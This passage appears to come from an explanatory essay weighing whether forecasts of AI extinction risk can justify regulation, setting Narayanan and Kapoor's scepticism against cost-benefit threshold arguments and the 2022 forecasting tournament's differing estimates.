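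They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that each fails for AI. One is to count past cases, as insurers do. But there are no past cases of superintelligence, and the comparisons people have tried, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or will lose control of it.

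The second way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they know the laws of motion and can count craters and nearby rocks. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies, governments and machines will behave. Carlsmith calculates a probability by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, but each of those is a judgement.

The remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers how they would react if the pair announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. Nobody would accept that number without evidence, and they argue that an expert's forecast about AI needs evidence too. They also argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned companies from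 publishing their AI models would burden many people, and would have to justify the ban to them with more than the median forecast from a survey.

The usual reply is that a government can't avoid relying on a probability, because doing nothing is also a decision. Suppose a safety law would cost the United States $10 billion and halve the risk of human extinction. If each of 340 million lives is worth $13 million, the law is worth passing when the risk is above about 1 in 220,000. A government that accepts these values but rejects the law because of its cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no official has estimated it. The AI Futures Project similarly objects to Narayanan and Kapoor that policymakers can't set "speculative" risks aside as a separate category.

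This reply shows that a decision has an implied threshold, but not that anyone knows whether the risk is above or below it. A government that refuses to pay for defences against an alien invasion also acts as if the risk were low, and nobody thinks it must first survey experts on aliens. A government might also reject the safety law because it doubts that the law would halve the risk. So Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the arithmetic and still ask for evidence that the danger is real and that the policy would reduce it.

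Unreliable forecasts may not matter much when deciding on cheap measures. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction is more than 800 times the threshold in the example, so the law would be worth passing if it worked, even if their estimate were far too high. Another reader of Hanania's essay argues that policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, because people should want to make either hundreds of times smaller.

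The disagreement between forecasters can determine whether an expensive measure seems worthwhile. Suppose a long pause in AI development would cost each American $85,000, about one person's share of a year's GDP, and would eliminate the risk of extinction. If a life is worth $10 million, the pause is worthwhile only when the risk is above 0.85%. It would be worthwhile at the 3% risk estimated by the tournament's specialists, but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Months of discussion between the two groups in 2022 didn't settle which was right, so a government that chose the pause would have to defend it with arguments about how AI systems behave and how well people can control them.
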